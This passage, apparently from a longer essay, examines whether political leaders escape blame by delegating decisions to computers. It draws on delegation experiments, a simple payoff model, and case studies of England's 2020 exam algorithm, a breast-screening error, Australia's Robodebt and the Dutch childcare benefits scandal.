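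Sætra could reply that this is why he leaves values to citizens, who should set the weights. But people who agree to "save lives and treat regions fairly" may not discover that they mean different things by "fairly" until their own hospital is at stake. A national budget contains many such choices. Citizens or a council would have to settle every weight, and so do much of the budgeting themselves, or leave some to the software's designers, as happened with the Dutch student grants. The critic Evgeny Morozov calls the belief that technology can fix any social problem "solutionism", and technology can't settle the choice between these two budgets.

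Some writers would also have the computer work out the aims. Hughes describes "coherent extrapolated volition", which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. A very powerful AI would work out what everyone would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and gradually steer the world towards that. Hughes compares this to a Communist Party that claims to know the workers' true interests better than they do. A northerner who objected to the southern budget could be told that a wiser version of herself supported it, and she would have no way to check. Hughes instead wants software without a will of its own that would help citizens watch their government, inform their debates and combine their decisions.

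Better judgement is a much stronger reason to let computers decide when people already agree on the aim. If one budget saved more lives in both regions at the same cost, hardly anyone would defend the other. The political scientists who oppose letting algorithms set aims accept their use in choosing means, provided that the aim is stable and similar decisions come up often. Some Danish municipalities, for instance, use algorithms to predict where elderly people will need help. In *Could robots do better than our current leaders?*, the public administration scholar Zeger van der Wal concludes that leaders should treat AI as a tool and sometimes defer to it. He offers the video referee at the 2018 football World Cup as a model, because it helped the human referee and most fans liked it. The example fits his conclusion but applies less well to politics, because both teams had accepted the rules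 before the match began.

### What a leader gains from being right

Even when a computer finds a better policy, the leader who adopts it gains votes only if voters notice the improvement and credit her for it. The policy may not produce results until after the next election. If robberies fall, voters can't easily tell whether her decision was the cause, and those who identify with another party may not believe that things have improved. Suppose four voters in ten notice the fall and half of them credit the government. The policy has then improved her standing with only two voters in ten, some of whom would have voted for her anyway.

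Accurate advice can also be unwelcome to a leader. A computer might find that a tax provision her party championed increases evasion. Knowing this would help the treasury but embarrass her. When Milan built a city data dashboard, politicians interfered with it before Expo 2015, evidently caring more about making the city look better than about learning from the data. Van der Wal adds that voters appreciate "likeable flaws" in politicians, so a leader who governed by flawless calculation might lose some of her appeal. Some voters say they would prefer AI to politicians, but that gives politicians no obvious reason to step aside.

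Voters are most likely to notice competence in an emergency, when bad decisions have quick and visible effects. Sætra similarly observes that technocracy tends to flourish in times of panic and crisis, because the need for effective policies is more obvious then. But he also reports that many machine-learning models had problems during the Covid-19 pandemic because they had learned from people's normal behaviour. A leader may therefore have the most to gain from a computer's judgement when it is least reliable.

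## Can a leader escape blame by letting a computer decide?

Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He attributed this to voters' "negativity bias", meaning that they are more sensitive to real or possible losses than to gains. His examples of blame avoidance include keeping an issue off the agenda, finding a scapegoat and "passing the buck" to another decision-maker. A leader could use a computer as a scapegoat or pass the buck to it.

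The tactic is much older than computers. Machiavelli advised princes to let others enact unpopular measures while they handed out favours. In *Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms*, Fiorina (1982) asked why legislators often set up an agency to regulate an industry when they could write the rules into a statute and let the courts enforce them. One possible reason is that regulating directly can hurt them politically. A legislator can vote for clean rivers and leave an agency to decide which factories must pay for them. Fiorina also considered less cynical reasons, such as a belief that agencies do the job better, and drew no firm conclusions.

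*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) gives examples of blame-shifting from finance and business. The economist Vaubel argued in 1986 that the International Monetary Fund serves as a scapegoat because it imposes harsh conditions on borrowers, who then resent the Fund instead of the lending governments. The McShane Group, a consultancy for companies in trouble, advertised temporary executives who could make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leaders could take over with a clean reputation.

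When a leader hands off a decision to avoid blame, whoever takes it over may also get the credit if it goes well, and voters may blame her for giving it away.

### Why a leader might prefer a worse decider

A short formula shows how these considerations combine. Suppose a decision fails with probability p. Success earns credit worth C, and failure brings a penalty of L. The leader receives a share c of the credit and a share s of the penalty, so her expected payoff is

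(1 − p)·c·C − p·s·L

The numbers below are illustrative. C is 20 and L is 100, so voters punish failure five times as heavily as they reward success.

| Who decides | Chance of failure (p) | Share of credit (c) | Share of blame (s) | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| A worse machine that takes most of the blame | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −2.5 |
| A worse machine that takes no blame | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | −17.5 |
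| A better machine that takes no blame | 0.10 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |

If she decides alone, she can expect 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −4. If she hands the decision to a machine that fails more often, but gets half the credit for its successes and only 40% of the blame for its failures, she can expect 0.75 × 0.5 × 20 − 0.25 × 0.4 × 100 = −2.5. She is better off with the machine, although the public suffers a failure in 25% of cases instead of 20%. If her share of the blame, s, is above about 0.46, she does better deciding alone, because 7.5 − 25s is then below −4.

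A leader would gain by handing decisions to a machine that failed in only 10% of cases, even if she took all the blame. Avoiding blame therefore makes the most difference when the machine is no better than she is, because it can give her a reason to hand over when the machine's competence does not.

All four payoffs are negative, so she would do better still by not deciding at all, for a payoff of zero. This is why the politicians Weaver describes try to keep some issues off the agenda. Delegation becomes attractive when a leader can't avoid a decision, as when an office has to answer a claim or a school system has to issue grades.

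The result also depends on voters punishing failure much more than they reward success. If the reward and the punishment were both 20, the leader would expect 12 from deciding alone and 5.5 from the worse machine, so she would keep the decision. In research on welfare reforms, voters rewarded governments for expanding benefits about as much as they punished them for cutting benefits, which gives some reason to doubt that the imbalance is always large. Some decisions still have this imbalance. Few people thank a minister when exam grades come out as expected, but many would complain if they did not.

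### Blaming a delegate, and blaming a die

Whether a leader gains from a handover depends heavily on s. Bartling and Fischbacher measured something close to s in laboratory experiments in Zurich that began in 2006. They put students in groups of four and asked one student in each group, the decision-maker, to divide 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. The fair division gave everyone 5 points. The unfair one gave 9 each to the decision-maker and a second student, the delegate, and 1 each to the two receivers. The decision-maker could choose between these two divisions or make the delegate choose. One receiver, picked at random, could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the others.

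When decision-makers chose the unfair division themselves, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from them. When a delegate chose it, receivers took an average of 3.96 points from the delegate and 1.31 from the decision-maker. In the formula, s was about 0.31.

Decision-makers seem to have expected this. In a version without punishment, 17% delegated, compared with 56% when receivers could punish. About 40% of delegates chose the unfair division, which enriched the decision-maker too. Delegating was the most profitable choice, earning an expected 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair division and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. When another set of students played ten rounds in changing groups, receivers did not learn to punish delegation more harshly, while decision-makers learned to delegate more, with the rate rising from 53% in the first five rounds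 to 66% in the last five.

Bartling and Fischbacher argue that receivers spared decision-makers who delegated, even though these decision-makers could have guaranteed a fair division, because people blame whoever did most to make the bad outcome likely. Before anyone acts, the chance of an unfair division in this game is about 39%, because 17% of decision-makers choose it themselves and another 56% delegate to someone who chooses it 40% of the time. Once the decision-maker delegates, the chance is 40%, and once the delegate chooses the unfair division, it is 100%. The decision-maker has therefore added about one percentage point and the delegate 60. This measure of responsibility predicted the punishments better than either the outcome or the unkindness of each person's intentions.

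Bartling and Fischbacher also let some decision-makers delegate to a computerised die, which everyone knew would choose the unfair division 40% of the time. When it did, receivers took 2.98 points from the decision-maker, compared with 4.64 when the decision-maker chose the unfair division directly. The decision-maker therefore kept about 64% of the blame, far more than after delegating to a person.

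The difference is large enough to change the leader's choice in the illustrative example. With a share of 0.31, her payoff from the worse machine is about −0.2, and she hands the decision over. With a share of 0.64, it is about −8.5, and she decides herself. Her choice therefore depends largely on whether citizens see a government computer as something that makes choices, like the delegate, or as a device the leader set going, like the die.

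People may blame an intermediary who has little power. In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, Oexl and Grossman (2013) gave the intermediary a choice between two unfair outcomes. Receivers still punished decision-makers less for acting through the intermediary than for being unfair directly. They did not blame the intermediary in the same way if he could only start a random draw. By analogy, a system that appears to weigh each case and give reasons might take more of the blame than a fixed formula would, even if the minister had ruled out every good option in advance.

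The Zurich explanation also suggests a limit. A leader raises the chance of failure if she knowingly picks a machine that decides worse than she does. If citizens think that software, like a die, cannot be responsible for anything, then she is responsible for the whole increase. She would then escape blame most easily when voters didn't know how often the machine failed.

### Blaming a machine

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) compared human and artificial delegates. In 2019, 149 people at a German university solved ten visual puzzles each. They then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine if another participant received a bonus. Some could delegate to a person and others to an algorithm, which the experimenters had made exactly as accurate as the people in the room. The participant whose bonus was at stake could then raise or lower the decider's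 pay by up to €4.

After a failure, people in the machine group who had relied on their own answers received an average reward of €0.85, while those who had delegated to the algorithm received €1.30. In the group with human delegates, the corresponding rewards were €0.73 and €0.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People who delegated to the algorithm also lost no recognition when it succeeded. If the same were true of politicians, c would stay at 1, and the leader in the example would gain from the handover as long as her share of the blame was below 0.76. She would therefore gain even if people blamed the machine as little as they blame a die.

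This is weak evidence that machines are better scapegoats than people. Feier and colleagues do not report directly testing whether people gained more by delegating to a machine than to a person, and a gain that is statistically significant in one group but not in another doesn't establish that the groups differ. The algorithm also did little to reduce the penalty for failure. People who relied on their own answers earned €1.53 less when they failed than when they succeeded, and people who delegated to the algorithm earned €1.40 less, a reduction of only about 8%. Most of the advantage of using the algorithm came from higher rewards whether people succeeded or failed.

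In much larger experiments in the United States, advice from an algorithm gave the decision-maker no protection from blame. Researchers told respondents about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone. In others the judge followed or overruled advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Before analysing the data, the researchers registered their predictions that respondents would blame the judge less for following a mistaken algorithm and more for overruling a correct one.

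In two samples totalling 2,765 people, respondents instead blamed the judge slightly more, whether the judge followed the algorithm or overruled it. On a scale from 0 to 1, following the algorithm added about 0.09 to the judge's blame, and overruling it added about 0.06. Advice from the probation officer did not have a significantly different effect. Respondents did blame the algorithm when its advice was wrong, but they did not blame the judge any less. The total blame therefore grew in this experiment, although the formula, which treats s as the leader's share of a penalty, may suggest that she and the machine divide a fixed amount.

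The effects were small and did not change whether respondents would vote for the judge. When the researchers repeated the main comparisons with another 1,423 people in 2022, the differences from a judge deciding alone were no longer statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that s stayed close to 1. In the illustrative example, the leader would then be much worse off using the worse machine.

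Respondents' comments suggest why the advice did not help. Many said that judges should use their own judgement because "they hold the office". In the 2022 sample, the view that the judge should have relied more on himself accounted for about two thirds of the small increase in blame for following the algorithm, although the researchers warn that this type of analysis is fragile. When the judge overruled the algorithm, the respondents who trusted experts most blamed him about 33% more than those who trusted them least. A politician whose supporters distrust experts may therefore risk little by ignoring a computer.

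Citizens often have to decide whether to blame an institution rather than one identifiable person, such as a judge. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* reports a preregistered experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Participants held public organisations just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as by a human, but they assigned more responsibility to an organisation that developed the algorithm itself than to one that got it from outside. A leader who wants to escape blame may therefore gain more from hiring a contractor than from automating the decision. This fits the Zurich results, because a contractor is made up of people who can be blamed.

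By contrast, *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness* (2024) reports that 1,098 citizens in a Chinese survey experiment blamed government authorities less for administrative errors when AI had made or assisted the decision than when officials had made it alone. Information about how deserving the victims were increased the blame. If the result holds outside the survey, some governments could reduce the blame they receive by automating decisions, at least for ordinary errors.

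### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement probably arises because the studies involved different kinds of failure. The unfair delegates in Zurich knowingly enriched themselves at the receivers' expense, and the receivers could punish them for it. In the German experiment, delegates who failed had only got a puzzle wrong, and participants could change only the pay of the person who had delegated. This may explain why delegating to another human shifted most of the blame in Zurich and hardly any in Germany. Errors and discrimination are also different kinds of failure, so the Chinese and Dutch results contradict each other less directly than they seem to.

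People also expect more personal involvement in some decisions than in others. Hardly anyone thinks a student has a duty to solve ten puzzles personally, but deciding whether to send a defendant to prison is a judge's job. Voters might accept a minister using software to calculate child benefit but object if she let it decide whether to close a hospital. If so, computers would give leaders the least protection from blame for the decisions they most want to avoid.

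How close the person is to the decision could also matter. The fictional judge considered the case and signed the order, whereas a minister who approves an automated system may never see a case file. Feier and colleagues mention the researcher Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator takes the blame for an accident he could not control. In a benefits office, the operator could be the caseworker who accepted the computer's recommendation. The minister would then escape blame because it fell on an official who may have had little authority over the outcome. She might have shifted the blame without a computer, as Fiorina's legislators do when they set up an agency.

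*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) cites research showing that people blame an AI less than a human who commits the same moral violation. This could mean that people are more forgiving when an AI does harm, which would help the leader who installed it. It could also mean that they don't think an AI can deserve blame, and so look for a person to hold responsible. The American respondents blamed both the algorithm and the judge.

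Participants in the laboratory experiments gave up or awarded real money, but only small sums, while survey respondents considered imaginary deaths or injustices and had nothing at stake. The surveys also left out the opposition parties and journalists who can keep public attention on a real case. None of these experiments involved an elected politician who risked losing office. Most of the studies of machines took place before late 2022, when ChatGPT made talking to AI common, and people who are used to such systems may judge those who use them differently.

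Lufthansa had little success when it blamed its software for higher fares. After its smaller rival Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, passengers noticed that Lufthansa was charging much more for domestic flights. According to Feier and colleagues, Lufthansa said its automated booking system had responded to higher demand. The public remained angry, and the head of Germany's competition authority said that companies "can't hide behind algorithms". The software was a poor excuse because passengers knew that Lufthansa profited from the higher prices. A government that saves money by wrongly refusing benefits would have the same difficulty blaming a computer.

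A leader can make things worse by letting someone else deliver bad news. Garofalo and Rott, in *Shifting blame*, ran a game in which either the decision-maker or a spokesperson told recipients how money had been divided. When blame could be shifted, recipients punished both of them more often and more heavily if the spokesperson announced an unfair division. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered the message. The study did not test machines, but a letter from a computer might also annoy people more than the decision alone would. In a separate survey of 1,460 American adults, some failures of fairness, transparency or human responsiveness in automated systems lowered respondents' opinion of the government that used them. A leader can therefore be blamed for how a system treats people as well as for what it decides.

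### Relief without forgiveness

Like the president in *Colossus*, leaders may want to hand over difficult decisions just to be rid of them, even if nobody else would blame them any less. Hüholt and Szech studied this motive in two online experiments with 5,639 participants. Participants could choose between two real donations, either $5 to provide a mosquito net for one child or $7 to provide vitamin A for seven children. Depending on their group, they could instead leave the choice to either another participant or an AI they knew nothing about. If they did, they would never learn which charity received the money.

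Most people in both experiments made the decision themselves, but more delegated it to the AI than to another person. In the first experiment, which used mainly students, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to another person. In the second, which used broader samples in Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%.

People delegated to an AI more often when the donation was real (29.7%) than when it was imaginary (25.9%), but they delegated to another person less often when it was real (15.9%, compared with 20.7%). Hüholt and Szech think that it is hard to justify giving a moral choice to another ordinary person, whereas an AI lets people tell themselves that they have found a better way to decide. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said that it would decide better, compared with 4% of those who delegated to a person. People who delegated also reported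 feeling less responsible, especially if they had delegated to the AI. Delegating may not have caused this, because people less inclined to feel responsible may have been readier to delegate.

Participants also seem to have adjusted their opinion of the AI to suit themselves. On a five-point scale, they rated its ability to make such decisions at 2.81 when they could delegate a real donation to it, and at 2.63 when the donation was imaginary. The experimenters had assigned them to these groups at random and given both groups the same information about the AI. When participants could delegate to another person instead, their opinion of AI was the same whether or not the donation was real. The shift is small, but it is relevant to the argument that leaders will hand over decisions because computers judge better. A leader who sincerely says that a system judges better than she does may believe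 it partly because she wants to be rid of the decision.

Delegating to a computer can appeal to a decision-maker who stands to profit from unethical behaviour. Hüholt and Szech cite an argument by Köbis and colleagues (2021) that acting through an AI makes such behaviour easier by creating psychological distance and reducing guilt. They also cite an experiment by Krügel and colleagues (2023) in which people left a machine's decision uncorrected when it benefited them. Similarly, a minister could fail to question a system whose errors all saved the treasury money, even without having asked it to cheat anyone. But another experiment cited by Hüholt and Szech found that people behaved about as selfishly when they shared a decision with a computer as with a human, so the machine may add little to the ordinary effect of sharing responsibility.

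These findings come from private individuals choosing between charities and may not apply to politicians, who decide on behalf of others. In Freisinger and Schneider's (2024) study of imaginary layoffs, people deciding for others were less keen to delegate to AI than people deciding for themselves. In the German puzzle experiment, 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to another person, a difference that could be due to chance. The people who delegated were mainly those who doubted their own answers.

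A leader's choice depends on how much blame she expects to escape, and she could easily overestimate it. Dong and Bocian (2024), whom Hüholt and Szech cite, found that when a person and an AI do something wrong together, people assign more responsibility to the AI if they were the person involved than if someone else was. Suppose the leader in the illustrative example expects to take 40% of the blame, but voters give her 90%. She hands the decision to the computer expecting −2.5 and gets −15 on average. She would have done better to decide for herself, and the public would have had fewer failures.

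This mistake may not last. The students in Zurich delegated more as they learned that it benefited them. Politicians could learn that it doesn't benefit them by watching what happens to colleagues who rely on a machine, as the British minister responsible for exam grades did in 2020 and Australian ministers did in the debt-recovery scheme known as Robodebt.

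## Who was blamed when government algorithms failed?

Unlike the people in the experiments, the politicians who had to answer for failed algorithms could lose office. On 26 August 2020 Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, told pupils at a Leicestershire school that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. Two years earlier Jeremy Hunt, the health secretary, had told MPs that an algorithm had caused women to miss cancer screenings. Australian and Dutch ministers also had to answer for automated systems that had helped officials wrongly demand money from many thousands of people.

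### England's exam grades

The government cancelled school exams in England in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic, but students taking A-levels, which decide most university places, still needed grades. According to Whittaker's *Boris Johnson claims exams fiasco has been ‘sorted out’*, schools assessed their own students and exam boards then standardised the results. Ofqual, the exams regulator, designed the standardisation formula to keep grades in line with earlier years. Teachers had proposed far more high grades than exams usually produce.

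For each subject, a school submitted a proposed grade for every student and a ranking from strongest to weakest. The formula started with the grades the school's students had achieved in that subject in recent years, adjusted them for the new group's earlier exam results, and assigned the resulting grades in rank order. Teachers' proposed grades counted fully only in very small classes.

Suppose a school has 20 maths students, its teachers propose five A grades, and the formula allows two. The students ranked third, fourth and fifth then get a B or lower. Their grades fall because of what earlier students at the school achieved, not because anyone reviewed their work and found it worse than the teachers thought.

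When the A-level results came out on 13 August, the formula had lowered nearly 40% of the grades that teachers had proposed. Students protested, and some had already lost university places. Four days later, ministers and Ofqual gave students their teachers' grades, except where the formula's grade was higher.

Johnson made his remark nine days later, as Tes' *PM blames grading crisis on ‘mutant algorithm’* (2020) reports. The formula was a fixed set of calculations that held grades down because that was its purpose, although the word "mutant" suggests that it had changed by itself into something its makers never intended. Ofqual told a House of Commons committee that it had to carry out the education secretary's policy unless this directly contradicted its legal duties, which included maintaining standards from year to year. *Johnson blames ‘mutant algorithm’ for exams debacle* (Trendall,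 2020) quotes Labour's education spokeswoman, Kate Green, who said that Downing Street and the education department had set out how they wanted the algorithm to work and had ignored weeks of warnings.

Two officials lost their jobs. Sally Collier, the head of Ofqual, stepped down on 25 August. Labour accused ministers of making the regulator a "fall guy", according to PoliticsHome's *Boris Johnson claims A-Level and GCSE results crisis was caused by a "mutant algorithm"*. The next day the education department announced that Jonathan Slater, its most senior civil servant, would leave on 1 September. The Canary reports the official reason, that Johnson saw "a need for fresh official leadership", and describes Slater's departure as effectively a sacking.

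Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, denied forcing Collier out and blamed the "unprecedented" situation caused by the pandemic, according to The London Economic. He faced calls to resign but kept his post until Johnson dismissed him in September 2021, 13 months after the results. By then he faced other complaints about his handling of schools during the pandemic, so it is hard to say how much the grades contributed to his dismissal.

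Johnson's remark drew ridicule and an immediate reply from the opposition, so the algorithm probably didn't protect anyone. The officials' departures probably did more to protect Williamson, because they showed the public that somebody had been held responsible for the mistake.

### The screening failure that the algorithm did not cause

On 2 May 2018, Hunt told MPs that "a computer algorithm failure dating back to 2009" had affected the national breast screening programme, according to the House of Commons debate record, *Breast Cancer Screening* (2018). He estimated that 450,000 women aged 68 to 71 had missed their final invitation, and that up to 270 might have had their lives shortened.

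Hunt commissioned the Independent Breast Screening Review (2018), which reported in December that the computer systems were old and awkward but had broadly worked as designed. Women received an invitation every three years, and the software selected them by year of birth. Most of the women in question received no invitation at 70 because they had already had their last screening, up to three years earlier. The programme had worked that way since the late 1980s.

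The confusion came from a document that officials wrote in November 2013, which said that clinics should keep inviting women until they reached 71. The review's chairs believed this was a mistake. No minister had approved a new policy, and nobody had altered the software or told the clinics to change their practice. In 2018 officials at Public Health England, the agency that oversaw the programme, compared the invitations with the document and concluded that the software had failed. They applied the document to women whose screenings had been due from 2009, four years before the document existed.

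The chairs concluded that if the document had not changed the policy, then "there was no incident". They did find that about 5,000 women had missed an invitation. Staff had made errors while working with two complicated systems, and one algorithm did not fit how clinics invited women. The National Audit Office (2019) traces how the government's estimate of women affected fell from 450,000 to 174,000 and then to 122,000. The estimate of lives possibly shortened also fell. Digital Health's *Hunt reveals revised breast cancer IT scandal figures* reports that it was down to fewer than 75 in June. The final estimate was between zero and 34, according to the government's response to the review, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Independent Breast Screening Review* (2018).

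Hunt seems to have blamed the algorithm in good faith. The explanation came from his officials, and the chairs thought he was right to tell Parliament, given that advice. But the case shows how easily people accept that a computer is to blame. The researchers whose trial used the suspect algorithm had told Public Health England that it was not excluding anyone, and one of the agency's own specialists had given similar advice. The agency did not fully consider either warning. Blaming the software also meant officials did not have to ask who had written the 2013 document, and the review never established how the document was approved.

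Some commentary still repeats the false explanation after its correction. In *Why politicians love to blame an algorithm*, Bartlett predicts that "it was the algorithm" will become a common excuse, and uses Hunt's statement as his main example. His prediction may be right, but he accepts Hunt's excuse himself when he writes that scores of women died early because of an algorithm.

### Robodebt

Australia's scheme did far more damage than either English case. It was meant to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. Recipients reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office held a figure for the whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software divided the annual figure by 26, treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight, and looked for fortnights in which the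 person had reported less.

This works only for people with steady earnings. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income while she claims a benefit of $600 a fortnight. For simplicity, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
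| Averaged earnings per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claimed | $150 |
| Supposed overpayment per fortnight | None | $450 |

Her annual income of $26,000 is correct in both sets of records and she owes nothing, but the software calculates a debt of 13 × $450, or $5,850. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the scheme for the later inquiry, explains in The Conversation that students were especially at risk because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

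The software then prompted her to prove that she had not under-reported. If she did not, perhaps because she no longer had payslips from several years earlier, the department demanded the money. Compliance officers had sometimes averaged incomes before, but as a last resort, after looking for evidence from employers and others. The new system skipped that search and removed the official who might have noticed that she had been out of work, so she had to find the evidence herself.

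Officials in the Department of Human Services devised the scheme in late 2014. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, authorised them to develop it in February 2015, and a cabinet committee approved it the next month. By Christmas 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, a law magazine. Public criticism led to a pause in January 2017, but the scheme resumed after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, found that it complied with the law. The government kept raising debts from averages alone until November 2019, two months after its Solicitor-General had advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful.

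According to Mortgage Business, the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Some lost money without warning. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that in 2017 the welfare agency took $11,500 from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother. The government cancelled the debts, repaid what it had collected and settled a class action. In September 2025 it agreed to pay victims a further $475 million in compensation. Taxpayers bore these costs, and no minister or official paid them personally.

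Morrison, prime minister since 2018, apologised in Parliament for the distress but did not admit legal liability, as TRT World's *Australia to probe scheme that ripped $1.2B from welfare recipients* reports. Labor promised an inquiry during the 2022 election campaign. Morrison lost the election, though many other issues influenced it. The resulting Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations in 2023. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the new prime minister, Albanese, quoted its verdict that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

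The Royal Commission criticised Morrison over two documents. In February 2015 he signed a brief which said the plan might need a change in the law. The proposal that went to the cabinet committee in March said no change was needed and didn't mention averaging. The Commission thought he should have asked why the advice had reversed, and that by not asking he had allowed cabinet to be misled. It referred him and five officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

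The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people referred to it over the Robodebt scheme. Mondaq's *The NACC confirms investigation of 6 referrals from the Robodebt Scheme* recounts that the commission's inspector then criticised its head for not withdrawing fully from that decision despite a conflict of interest, and that a former High Court judge reconsidered the matter. In March 2026 the commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had misled colleagues in 2015 about whether the scheme would use averaging, and Serena Wilson had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

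The investigators cleared Morrison partly because he had too much to review. The scheme was one of 51 proposals from his portfolio in that budget. The committee met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks, and its members relied mainly on finance department summaries. The investigators concluded that ministers in this position had to trust their departments, and that Morrison had no reason to suspect this proposal. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he had formal authority, but overload had moved real authority to his officials.

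The two inquiries partly addressed different questions. The Royal Commission relied on the cabinet rule that ministers are fully responsible for the accuracy of their submissions. The anti-corruption body was looking for personal dishonesty, and it accepted that a minister can be responsible to cabinet for a department's failure without being at fault. Morrison's (2026) *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* presents the outcome as clearing him of misleading cabinet. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* objects that investigators questioned 39 witnesses in private and accepted self-serving accounts.

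The same article claims that the scheme's projected savings of about $1 billion helped Morrison become Treasurer in September 2015. It offers no evidence for this, though the order of events suggests a link. Morrison could claim credit for the savings as soon as they appeared in the budget, but an official inquiry did not hold him responsible for the scheme's failure until eight years later.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

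From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to score applications for childcare benefit, which helps parents with nursery costs. Officials examined the applications with high scores. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, so the model disproportionately flagged people from immigrant backgrounds.

The model was a decision aid, and much of the harm happened after it produced a score. Officials and courts read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit if they could not account for a small part of it. Many parents faced demands for tens of thousands of euros. About 26,000 parents were wrongly suspected of fraud between 2013 and at least 2019, according to KidzSearch's *Childcare benefits scandal*. A fairer model would have spread the investigations differently, but the parents it picked would still have faced financial ruin over minor errors.

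Dutch ministers faced more serious political consequences than those in England or Australia. The scandal became public in September 2018, and Menno Snel, the junior finance minister responsible, resigned in December 2019. A parliamentary inquiry then found that families had suffered an "unparalleled wrong" and criticised politicians, tax officials and judges. Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, stepped down as the Labour Party's lead candidate. The whole cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. BBC News' *Dutch Rutte government to resign over child welfare fraud scandal* (2021) quotes the prime minister, Mark Rutte, as saying "The buck stops here."

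Political pressure helped bring about the Dutch cabinet's resignation. IamExpat's *Dutch cabinet resigns in wake of childcare benefit scandal* reports that Jesse Klaver, an opposition leader, had threatened a motion of no confidence and that 20 families had begun legal action against current and former ministers. The government had also promised each victim €30,000.

The resignation did little damage to Rutte's career, however. Reuters' *Dutch Government Resigns Over Childcare Subsidies Scandal* (2021) reported that his cabinet stayed on as a caretaker to manage the pandemic, and that an election was already due on 17 March. Wim Voermans, a professor of constitutional law, argued in Leiden University's *Rutte cannot fully hide behind indirect responsibility* (2021) that Rutte shared responsibility, and questions followed about whether he could lead his party into the campaign. He did, and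 the party again won the most seats. In January 2022 he became prime minister of a new government of the same four parties.

### Where the blame went, and how fast

| Case | Leaders' public explanation | Officials | Ministers | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam grades | A "mutant algorithm" | Two left within three weeks | Education secretary dismissed in a later reshuffle | 13 months from the results to his dismissal |
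| Breast screening | A "computer algorithm failure" | Review criticised the agency but no individual | None lost office over it | Seven months until the review rejected the explanation |
| Robodebt | Departments gave wrong advice | Two found corrupt, none prosecuted | Royal Commission criticised Morrison, later inquiry cleared him | Over six years from public criticism to the Royal Commission's report |
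| Dutch childcare benefits | The cabinet was responsible | Inquiry criticised tax officials | One resigned in 2019, the whole cabinet in 2021 | 28 months from exposure to the cabinet's resignation |

The machine did not take the blame for long in any of the four cases. Opponents rejected Johnson's explanation at once, and the review disproved Hunt's. In Australia and the Netherlands, the argument was mostly about people, even though software had selected the victims or calculated their debts. Investigators who can read emails and question witnesses can usually find out who chose the rule, and blaming the computer then no longer works.

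Blame lasted longer when it fell on officials than when it fell on the system. Collier and Slater had left before any inquiry could settle who had decided what. Morrison escaped blame because Australian departments were found to have failed to advise him. Similarly, in the Zurich experiments, delegating to a person protected the decision-maker more than delegating to a die. A leader who automates a decision still has officials who bought, designed or ran the system, and they make more convincing scapegoats than the system.

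The Dutch cabinet is the exception, perhaps partly because an election was two months away. Resigning that late gave up little power, and staying meant facing a possible vote of no confidence. The coalition parties also shared the embarrassment, so none could easily claim innocence.

Delayed punishment can protect a leader even if the machine takes none of the blame. In the earlier example, the worse machine that took no blame brought the leader an average of 7.5 in credit and 25 in penalties. If there is only a 40% chance that the penalty arrives while she is still in office, her payoff is 7.5 − 0.4 × 25 = −2.5. That is better than the −4 she gets by deciding herself, if voters punish her own mistakes immediately.

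It is less clear whether automation causes such delays. The exam formula's errors all reached students on the same morning, and the government dropped the formula four days later. Robodebt and the Dutch tax authority notified people one letter at a time, and many recipients must have wondered whether the mistake was theirs. Human caseworkers could also spread errors out this way, but sending 20,000 notices a week would take many more of them, and some might object to the notices.

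### Failures that never became scandals

These cases are famous because somebody exposed them and an inquiry or a parliament followed up. If a leader had successfully used a computer to avoid blame, there would probably have been no inquiry, so the case would not appear here. This could skew the evidence considerably. Suppose government automated systems fail seriously 100 times, and leaders escape blame in 60 of those failures. If 5% of those 60 become scandals, and half of the other 40 do, the public hears of 23 scandals. Leaders are blamed in 20 of those scandals, or 87%, even though they escaped blame in 60% of all the failures.

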